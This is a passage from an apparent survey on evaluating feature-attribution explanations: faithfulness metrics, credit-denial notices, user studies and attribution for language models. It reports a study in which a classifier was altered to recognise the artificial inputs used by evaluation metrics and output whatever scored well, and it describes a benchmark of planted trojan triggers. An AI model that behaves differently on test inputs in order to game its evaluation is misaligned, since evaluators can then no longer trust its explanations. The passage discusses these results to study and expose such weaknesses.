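Zhou and Shah changed the explanation and kept the model fixed. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) instead changed how a text classifier responds to the incomplete texts used to compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while preserving its predictions and explanations on ordinary texts. A text reduced to a tenth of its words, or missing its most important tenth, looks unlike a real document, so a model can learn to recognise it and give whatever output scores well.

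If we count sufficiency so that higher is better, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to the model's confidence on the explanation alone minus its confidence on the rest of the text, which can't exceed 1. The manipulation raised the average sum from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The comprehensiveness of attention weights on the reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of Integrated Gradients on BoolQ from 0.03 to 0.73. With the manipulation, words highlighted at random reached 0.65 on the reviews, while LIME, the best real explainer without it, had 0.38.

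The altered classifier is a new model, and the values describe it correctly, since its output on incomplete texts does depend on the highlighted words. But a user wants to know how the model treats whole texts, and the alteration did not change that. Hase and colleagues had warned that off-manifold inputs make such gaming possible, and this experiment shows how much gaming they allow.

Only someone who controls the model can use this trick, such as a company that supplies both the model and the evidence for its explanations. A researcher comparing explainers on somebody else's classifier can't. The altered inputs must also be easy to tell apart from real ones. That would be harder for our lender, because a real customer might have the same credit record as one with a single problem reset, and changing that record's score could change a real decision.

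Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a benchmark meant to detect explainers whose highlights encode the label without giving evidence for it. For example, an explainer could highlight a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X trains a separate model on texts with random words missing, then tests whether it can predict the label from the highlights alone. Hsia and colleagues produced highlights using only the classifier's predicted label and general word statistics. With ten highlighted words, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full texts to pass. With one word, its accuracy was only 61.5%, so EVAL-X still caught very short codes.

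The highlighted words are some evidence that a review is positive, since they are typical of positive reviews. But they don't explain how the model reached its prediction, because two classifiers that made the same predictions for different reasons would get identical highlights.

### Choosing the settings afterwards

Someone who can't change the model or the explanation can still change the metric's settings. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) varied the settings of a metric like the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The settings were the number of pixels removed at each step, what replaces them, and whether the importances are normalised first. All the options are common in the literature, and they give 18 combinations. The explainers were the gradient, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output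 back through the network layer by layer.

| Images and settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, random noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Handwritten digits, blurring | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |
| Chest X-rays, standard settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chest X-rays, settings chosen for the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chest X-rays, settings chosen for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

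On the digits, replacing noise with blurring moved LRP from last place to first. On the X-rays, each of the three explainers could come out best, although the gradient and KernelSHAP each beat the other by only 0.4 and the paper gives no margin of error for these values. On ImageNet, by contrast, the gradient stayed ahead in every comparison shown. A value reported without a comparison is even less informative, since choosing the settings freely lowered all three explainers' values on the digits from between 20 and 26 to about 7 or 8.

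Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks, where lower is better. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. Three interchangeable explainers would each average 0.33 under their formula, and the standard deviations were as large as 0.31, so the procedure mainly shows that the metric hardly separates them. The ImageNet results are also puzzling, because the gradient has the worst average rank there and so must have done badly under many settings, yet the search for settings that favour LRP found none in which LRP beat the gradient.

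Averaging over a setting makes sense when there is no reason to prefer one value to another, as with the number of pixels removed per step. It makes less sense when the setting determines which question is being answered. In the credit example, averaging the infidelity ranks over resets of one, two, three and four features favours A. But an applicant who can fix only one problem before reapplying should look only at single resets, where B does better.

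### When a high value is evidence

Optimising a metric is not wrong in itself. Despite their criticism, Hsia and colleagues say that benchmarks are meant to inspire such efforts, and point to the competition to lower error rates on ImageNet, which produced real advances in computer vision. If an applicant asks which single repair would lower her score most, comprehensiveness for one feature is itself the quality she wants, so searching for its maximum gives her the right answer, a drop of 4, without gaming the metric.

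Problems arise when a metric's value is taken to show more than the metric measures. *DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten faithfulness metrics in one framework and derives from it an objective for training an explainer, offered as a surrogate for the missing ground truth. Good values on those ten metrics then show that the training worked. Checking whether the explanations are faithful in a wider sense requires a test that was not used in training, and the more metrics the objective includes, the fewer are left for that check.

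If a held-out metric deletes features the same way as the target metric, it will repeat the target's mistakes, and if it measures a different property, a poor score may not mean the explanation is bad. Planted features are a stronger check because the evaluator knows something the explainer doesn't. Zhou and Shah point out that researchers hold back the true labels when they grade a classifier, whereas most explanation metrics use only the model and the input, which the explainer also has. The planted-feature check, however, applies only to models trained on altered data.

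Fixing the settings before seeing any results stops people from picking the ones that suit them. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, want standard metrics for this reason, and because regulators need something to hold companies to. But a standard can include a bad setting. If it required black replacement pixels, for instance, everyone who used it would understate the importance of dark regions. Standards also don't prevent what Hsia and colleagues did, because the owner of a model can learn from a published test which altered inputs to prepare for.

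How much a good score proves therefore depends on how easily a bad explanation could have got it. LIME's Δ of 0.649 is informative because random rankings got 0.006 on the same model, and the search, which optimized only Δ, got just 0.720. B's infidelity of 0 for single removals is perfect, but it is no reason to prefer B to A because B's method guarantees it. A nonzero value would have been more informative because it would have revealed a bug in the code.

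## Justifying a metric by what the explanation is used for

A metric that is hard to game may still measure something nobody needs. The metrics that disagree about explanations A and B are based on different changes to the applicant's record. We can't decide which changes matter without knowing what someone wants to find out. On this view, a metric is justified only relative to an end-task, the concrete question or decision that the explanation should help with.

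Suppose our applicant, who scores 9.5, gets a notice with two reasons and clears up both. The lender refuses scores above 5.

| Problems cleared up | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Short history and high credit use (B's top two) | 5.5 | refused |
| Delinquency and inquiries (A's top two) | 4 | accepted |
| High credit use and inquiries | 3 | accepted |
| High credit use and delinquency | 2.5 | accepted |

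A's notice gets her the loan and B's doesn't, because the second repair on B's list adds nothing to the first. But if the cut-off were 6, clearing up her credit use alone would be enough, while clearing up only the delinquency or only the inquiries would leave her at 6.5 or 7. An applicant who can manage only one repair would then be better off with B's notice. Neither explainer takes the cut-off into account, and neither do the faithfulness metrics applied to A and B so far, but a metric designed for this task would have to.

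### Turning the user's question into a test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument mathematical. It considers a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little. In a recourse task, the user asks whether to raise or lower the feature to get a better result. In a spurious-feature task, the user asks whether the output changes with a feature that should not affect it, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

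They treat each question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model belongs to a set $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$, for instance all models whose output rises with the feature near this input. The alternative is a set $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ with the contrasting behaviour. The user sees only the explanation $\Phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers grade the rule:

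$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst cases over all the models in the set (inf means the smallest value, or the limit if there is no smallest). A user who ignores the explanation and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which sum to 1. The explanation helps in this worst-case sense only if some rule achieves a sum above 1.

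The main theorem covers explainers that satisfy both completeness (the adding-up requirement) and linearity. Linearity concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to get the importance it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For every such explainer and every rule $h$, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

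$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h),$$

so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

A small example with two models shows how the proof works. Both models depend only on credit use, now measured as a percentage of the customer's limit. The applicant uses 50% and the baseline is 0%. The table gives each model's scores, which change linearly between the listed points.

| Credit use | Model 1 | Model 2 |
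|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 |

A complete and linear explainer must assign an importance of 2 to credit use in both models, since the score rises by 2 between the baseline and the applicant. Every other feature gets 0. But cutting her credit use to 40% would lower her score under model 1 and raise it under model 2. The explanation is the same in both cases, so any rule based on it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $q$. Its specificity is then at most $1-q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$.

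The general proof does the same for any two behaviours near the input. It keeps the model fixed there and changes it further away until the average output at the baseline produces the chosen importance.

The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is positive for one and negative for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, it can detect with perfect specificity and sensitivity whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Completeness, which Koenen and Wright expect of any reasonable explainer, is part of the problem in this task because it makes the importances depend on a baseline that the user isn't asking about.

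### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem requires a feature with many possible values and a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood. The class of models must also be flexible enough for the proof's construction. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most explainers describe a linear model correctly. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or SHAP with conditional replacement, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP.

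It is also a worst-case result, and trained models may not reach the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They conclude that the importance and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. But their proof treats the baseline's mean as 0, a condition missing from the stated result. If $n$ is 2 and the baseline is always 0.9, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

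The user is also restricted to the explanation of one input. Someone who also had the explanation for a customer with 40% credit use could tell the two models apart, because the importance for that customer is 1 under model 1 and 3 under model 2. But collecting explanations for many nearby inputs amounts to querying the model, which the user could do without an explainer.

The theorem doesn't cover the four yes-or-no features of the credit example, but the same problem occurs there. The formula $2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q$ also produces explanation A. Under that formula the best single repair is the delinquency, while under the lender's real formula it is the short history or the high credit use, and it is impossible to tell from A which formula is in use. The best single repair can be determined from B, but the combined contribution of the four problems can't, because the formula $4H + 4U + 3D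 + 2.5Q$ also produces B, with a total score of 13.5 instead of 9.5.

### Real networks and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the same problem arises with trained networks, using five tabular datasets (wines, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To determine the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then checked how well the importances predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output varied more than usual.

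SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks. On images, every explainer performed close to chance.

People use SHAP to predict what changing a feature would do, even though these tasks suit local explainers and SHAP wasn't designed to predict the effect of a small change. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The image results are less relevant to practice, because each feature was a single pixel and few people ask what one pixel does.

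Their alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether the output reacts to a feature, the user draws $n$ random values near the current one, runs the model on each, and looks for a change. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds $L$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues give this test a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

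$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features varied together. In their example with ten pixels, a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

For the credit model, 15 runs cover every combination of repairs, so the lender could list the ones that bring the score down to 5 or below. This is awkward for feature importance, because a question precise enough to justify a metric may also be precise enough to answer without an explanation. Explanations are still useful when the reader can't run the model or doesn't yet know what to ask. Our applicant can't run the model, and the law requires the lender to give her reasons.

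### The reasons in a credit denial notice

Shanklin and colleagues use denial notices to test how far a real setting can determine the choice of metric. The Wells Fargo procedure groups related features into factors that can appear on a notice, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. With a clean record as the reference, this gives explanation A, so our applicant's notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries.

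The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons in the notice to accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. A metric for notices therefore has to test whether an explanation matches the lender's own model. A metric that counted importance assigned to suppressor variables as an error would be wrong here, because the lender's formula may well score them.

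The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In a notice, the lender therefore claims only that certain factors were the main ones, and a metric such as infidelity, which checks the size of each importance score, tests more than that.

The purpose of the notice also helps with the choice of reference. The notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of accepting her, so the natural comparison is with an accepted applicant. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation uses the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the averages of all applicants, so the rules allow other comparisons too. Notices should also help people qualify next time, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference but illustrate their method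 with a much more favourable profile.

Even a reference near the cut-off doesn't fix the answer. In the credit example, several accepted profiles are possible:

| Problems in the reference profile | Its score | Shapley values for H, U, D, Q | Two reasons on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history and high credit use | 4 | 0, 0, 3, 2.5 | delinquency, inquiries |
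| Short history and delinquency | 3 | 0, 4, 0, 2.5 | high credit use, inquiries |
| High credit use and delinquency | 3 | 4, 0, 0, 2.5 | short history, inquiries |

How to treat the joint penalty remains open. Shapley values avoid counting it in full twice. But the duty to disclose the principal reasons doesn't determine how much of a joint effect belongs to each factor, and the purpose of helping applicants can favour counting it in full for both. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would lower her score most. Ranking factors by their individual drops isn't a general solution, because it gives neither factor any credit when either one alone is enough to trigger the penalty.

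Shanklin and colleagues compare repairs by how far they lower the log-odds. This is a rough guide to what helps an applicant, because she gets the loan only if her score reaches the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, correcting her credit use alone would lower the score by 4, and she would still be refused.

### The current rules

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the underlying requirements stayed in place.

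In April 2026 the bureau published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under that test, a neutral practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July and did not change the notice requirement. On 29 October two organisations sued over the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

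The change may affect which metric an auditor should use. Under the effects test, it mattered whether ethnic group predicted the score through a postcode, which conditional replacement can reveal. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy with the intention of favouring or harming a group. An auditor would need to know which fields the formula uses, which fixed replacement shows. The auditor would also need evidence of intent, which no importance score can provide. But the effects test still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws haven't changed, as Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. A lender may therefore need one metric for its mortgages and another for its credit cards.

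From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state has also adopted rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). The disclosure requirement weakens one objection to Shapley-based notices, since our applicant would see a wrong entry for her credit use even if the notice didn't name it, though she still wouldn't know that this was the entry most worth checking.

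The European Union's AI Act gives less guidance on which metric to use. Seth and Sankarapu cite its Article 13, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for people to interpret their output, and say that reliable metrics for this are missing. The article concerns the organisation that uses the system, so in credit scoring it protects the lender's ability to interpret the output, not the applicant's. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

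### Do better metric values help people?

If the purpose of an explanation is to help people understand a model, a good metric should predict how well they understand it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 online participants and three image classifiers. The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves in a way that non-experts find hard to work out. The third classified ImageNet photographs. It had got half of them wrong, and participants had to learn when it failed.

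Participants studied images together with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps from one explainer. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without seeing heatmaps, which could have given the answers away. A group's usefulness score is its accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who never saw an explanation, so 1 means no benefit. A control group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier.

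| Heatmaps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, did best on the huskies. By the last session, participants who had seen its heatmaps predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. On ImageNet, no explainer helped. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful explainer overall, although Grad-CAM has the higher average over the three tasks (1.11 against 1.09). With about 30 people in each group, a difference that small could be due to chance.

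None of the faithfulness metrics tested predicted which explainers would help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) returns to these tasks and describes the relation between faithfulness and usefulness as weak and possibly negative. On one dataset, the least complex explanations were the most useful. Each correlation was computed from only a handful of explainers, so a moderate relation could easily have been missed.

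Other comparisons, several of them reviewed in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also give metrics little support. In a 2021 study of image classification, Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between metric values and how well people performed with the AI's help. Participants often succeeded even when heatmaps highlighted the wrong place, probably because they could recognise the objects themselves. Kares and colleagues compared three explainers and found that the best one differed depending on whether they used metrics, people's ratings or people's performance. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on text and tables and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a classifier's answers for tables but not for text.

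Baer and colleagues object that explainers differ in more than faithfulness. One heatmap may also be simpler or easier to read than another, which makes it hard to say why people did better with it. Their experiment therefore varied only correctness. They invented a classifier for artificial time series, so they knew which stretch of each curve determined its answer. Four groups, with 200 people in total, saw heatmaps that overlapped with this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more curves.

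People's accuracy was lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. It was no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So correctness mattered, but not every improvement in it helped people. A difference of a few points between two explainers on a metric may be real but have no effect on users.

Predicting a model's answers is only a stand-in for what people want to do with an explanation. A loan applicant, for example, doesn't want to predict the lender's decisions about strangers. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues compared such stand-in tasks with real decisions and found that results on the stand-in tasks didn't predict results on the decisions. People's trust in a system and their preference for it also didn't predict how well they decided with its help. An evaluation with human participants, like a formula,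 can therefore fail to measure whether an explanation helps people do what they want to do.

### Finding planted faults

Engineers often want explanations to help them find faults. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) introduces a benchmark for this with 12 trojans of three types. A trojan is a fault planted during training that makes the network give the wrong answer when an image contains a particular trigger. The benchmark tests whether 16 explainers highlight the trigger when it is present. This is easier than an engineer's real problem because the test starts with images known to contain the trigger.

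The researchers compared each heatmap with a map that was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and averaged the absolute difference over all pixels. Most explainers usually beat an edge detector, but only one, occlusion, consistently beat a blank image.

This is a poor result, but the metric exaggerates it. Suppose the trigger covers 2% of the image. A blank image is wrong only on those pixels, so its average error is 0.02. A heatmap that marks the whole trigger with 1 and everything else with a faint 0.05 has an error of 0.049, more than twice as large, although an engineer would spot the trigger immediately in the heatmap and learn nothing from the blank image. The benchmark has a sensible end-task, but its formula for heatmaps doesn't measure success at that task. Still, the blank image is easy to beat, because a heatmap that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would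 have a lower error.

### The explanation or its reader

One objection to judging explanations by their use is that the result also depends on the reader, who may be clever enough to succeed with a bad explanation or careless enough to fail with a good one.

Experiments can remove part of this problem. Colin and colleagues gave each explainer to a different group of people and compared each group with people who had no explanation, so differences in general ability should mostly cancel out. This is also fairly cheap, at about $50 per explainer and task. But it doesn't help when an explanation is useful only to certain readers. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, only some participants did much better than chance even though the heatmaps were perfectly correct, so the other participants' failures don't show that the explanations were inaccurate. Some of those who predicted well described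 the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used, so predicting well doesn't prove that someone has understood the model.

The hypothesis tests of Bilodeau and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't depend on a particular reader. They check whether *any* rule could extract the answer from the explanation. If no rule can, more skilled readers won't help. In the credit example, nobody can work out the best single repair from A alone. If a rule exists and people still fail, the cause is the presentation, the instructions or the readers' knowledge.

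The reader's skill is sometimes relevant to the evaluation, too. A notice that only a statistician can interpret has failed as a notice, and an evaluation that ignored this would measure the wrong thing. But an explanation's usefulness can't replace its faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows.

A lender could evaluate its refusal notices in two steps. It would first calculate how many refused applicants would get the loan if they fixed everything on their notice, then ask real applicants what they would do after reading the notice. If the first check goes badly, clearer wording won't help. If only the second goes badly, there is no reason to replace the explainer.

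## Stating how far a metric's result applies

A lender that tests its own notices learns about its own model and applicants, but anyone who relies on published results has to judge whether they hold for a different model, dataset and group of people.

### From one model or kind of data to another

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 metrics to 17 explainers on two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects described by the coordinates of points on their surface). It uses three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data and covers 7,560 combinations.

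Within one kind of data, explainers mostly kept the same rankings across datasets and networks. The exceptions were Grad-CAM, its relatives, and LRP, which needs different rules for different network designs. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) also reports little variation between datasets of remote-sensing images, except for one metric on one dataset.

The rankings changed much more between kinds of data. LIME's median rank on the faithfulness metrics was 16th of 17 on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds, and KernelSHAP went from 15th to 7th. The ranks for medical scans are less trustworthy because three of the 11 faithfulness metrics put all 17 explainers in the same order, which is largely the order in which the paper lists them. That looks more like an error or a tie than a finding.

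The choice of metric also affected how explainers ranked. On images, occlusion ranked 2nd by faithfulness correlation but 16th by pixel flipping. For occlusion and three other explainers, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks along with their average. The spread shows readers when metrics conflict, but they still have to decide which metric fits their question.

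One well-known result also did not hold under other metrics. Hooker and colleagues had found large gains from VarGrad, which measures how much an explanation varies over noisy copies of the input, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness.

The newer comparisons are narrower. Pereira and colleagues used 32 tabular datasets but only three explainers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which also uses tabular data, concludes that no explainer is best under all conditions. Klein and colleagues left text out of LATEC because language has its own explainers and metrics, which they say makes a large comparison infeasible.

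### From images to tables, forecasts and regression

Many common metrics were designed for image classifiers. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a widely used software library of metrics, warn that it is often unclear how to configure such metrics for other data. Pereira and colleagues had this problem with selectivity, which Quantus implements only for images. They reshaped each record so that every column of the table acted as a pixel.

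That works for a metric that replaces one pixel at a time, but many image metrics remove square patches. Neighbouring pixels are related, whereas the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. If the credit table lists the short history next to high credit use, a patch of two columns resets both and lowers our applicant's score by 4. If the delinquency is next to the short history instead, the patch resets those two and lowers the score by 7.

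Entropy has a different problem because its maximum rises with the number of features. The maximum is 1.39 for the credit model and 7.48 for the largest dataset in Pereira and colleagues' study, which has 1,776 features. They found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features. An average over such datasets therefore partly reflects the number of features, unless the evaluator divides each value by its maximum. Image size also matters. Klein and colleagues noticed that complexity metrics first presented on small images rate Grad-CAM's compact patches as more complex than scattered pixels, because the metrics ignore where the pixels are.

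In forecasting, someone first has to construct the features. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) turns a history of sales into features such as the sales three days ago and the highest sales of the last three days. These overlap, so a metric that resets one and keeps the other can create a contradictory record. TsSHAP also computes its importances on a second model trained to imitate the forecaster. A good faithfulness value for the second model applies to the forecaster only if the two respond alike to the altered inputs.

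Moving from classification to regression can change a metric's formula. In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) measure how closely a simple model imitates a complex one. They use the share of decisions that match for classification, and 1 minus the average relative error for regression. They don't compare the two formulas on the same model, but the credit example allows it. Suppose the simple model is $2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q$ and the lender refuses scores above 5. The simple model makes the same decisions as the lender's formula on all 16 possible records, so its classification fidelity is 1. Its regression fidelity, calculated from the scores, is only 0.74, because it adds 2 points for every customer who has just one of the two joint problems.

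### From an average to one customer or one group

A correct global ranking can still mislead an individual applicant. Of the 100 customers from before, 49 have both a short history and high credit use, and 20 have a delinquency. Under A's method, the short history and the high credit use each average 0.98 points per customer, and the delinquency averages 0.6. The delinquency therefore ranks below both globally, although it ranks first for our applicant.

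Munoz and colleagues' rank alignment metric measures this gap. For each group, it divides the number of top features shared with the overall list by the number that appear in either list, then averages the results across groups. Suppose 20 customers also have recent inquiries, unrelated to the rest. The top two features overall are then the short history and the high credit use. Customers without a delinquency have the same top two, which gives 1. For customers with a delinquency, it ranks first, so their list and the overall list share only one of three features, which gives 1/3. The rank alignment is the average, 0.67.

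Averaging a metric's values hides similar differences. With single resets, A's infidelity is 2 for every customer with both joint problems and 0 for everyone else, so no customer has the average value of 0.98. In Pereira and colleagues' results for models of fairly high accuracy, the maximum sensitivity of feature ablation on cases that every model got wrong averaged 12.8 but ranged from 0 to 72.6 across models.

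If a metric's average score differs between men and women, the explanations may serve one group worse. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) looked for such gaps with six explainers, two types of model and three datasets, comparing men with women on two datasets and racial groups on the third. They found a significant difference in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%), where chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Of the 36 combinations of explainer, model and dataset, 20 had a gap on at least one metric, and half of those had a gap on only one, so checking a single metric would miss many gaps.

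Most of the gaps in faithfulness, measured by adding noise to the unimportant features, occurred with neural networks. But on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, three of the six explainers had gaps under logistic regression and none did under the neural network. A lender therefore can't assume that using a simple model will avoid these gaps.

A gap doesn't prove that the explainer treats a group badly. Dai and colleagues say that explanations may be longer for one group because the model uses more features for it. The same caution applies to gaps in faithfulness. In the credit example, if 60% of women and 40% of men had both joint problems, A's average infidelity would be 1.2 for women and 0.8 for men, although the method and the formula are the same for both. The women would still get the less accurate guide to single repairs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence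 (AI)* (2026) describes a gap with images, in a study where Grad-CAM's heatmaps were less focused on the relevant features for men.

### Explaining what a language model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An explanation can score each token of the prompt, but someone checking an answer usually wants to know which sentence or document supports it. *AttriBoT* (2024) therefore scores sources, which can be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. The choice of unit affects the result and the amount of computation. A prompt may keep its meaning after three tokens are deleted, but deleting three documents may remove all the evidence. If a prompt has 20 documents of 50 sentences each, removing each document in turn takes 20 runs of the model, and removing each sentence in turn takes 1,000. AttriBoT approximates these removals to save computation.

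The evaluator must also choose an output. A classifier produces one score for the predicted class, but a language model produces a probability for every token of a long response. Recent papers use four kinds of output:

| Output | Typical metric | Cost of each altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | change in its probability | one run |
| The original response, word for word | drop in its log-probability | one run |
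| A newly written response | similarity to the original | writing a whole response, then comparing the texts |
| The answer to a test question | share of correct answers | writing an answer, for questions with known answers |

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the next token. It blanks out the most important tokens, or all the others, and records the change in probability, much like comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For whole responses, *ContextCite* (2024) introduced the top-$k$ log-probability drop. If $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the sources and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-scoring ones, it is

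$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q).$$

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) computes the drop using the average log-likelihood, whereas ContextCite uses the total. If the average is per token, a drop of 0.1 for a 100-token response equals a drop of 10 in ContextCite's formula.

Both versions also depend on exact wording. Without a source, the model may give the same answer in other words, and the probability of the original response would fall even though the answer hasn't changed. Comparing a new response with the original avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) checks both whether the new text logically implies the original sentence and how similar the two are in meaning. Explainers that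 match words did better on the similarity measure because of the overlap in wording.

Published results often cover less than they seem to. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a method that traces importance through the model's own reasoning steps won all 40 deletion tests, with an average improvement of 11%. But the tests appear to combine five underlying explainers with two metrics, two models and two datasets, and both metrics reward a fall in the probability of the original output, so the results are closer to one finding repeated than to 40 independent findings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates six models, but on only seven prompts.

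*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a bias in two metrics made for text, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, Soft-NC removes it with that probability, and both measure how far the model's next-token prediction moves. If an explainer gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, Soft-NS keeps 60% of them on average. If another gives them 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, the ranking is the same but Soft-NS keeps only 41%, so the second explainer can look less sufficient just because the model receives less text.

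Their correction raises an explainer's scores to a power, chosen so that every explainer keeps the same share of words. In this example, squaring the first list gives the second, so the two explainers get the same value. With the correction, their own explainer did well at finding words whose removal matters, but no explainer was consistently best at finding words that suffice for the prediction. The correction doesn't make the altered texts more natural, since they still contain blanked-out words.

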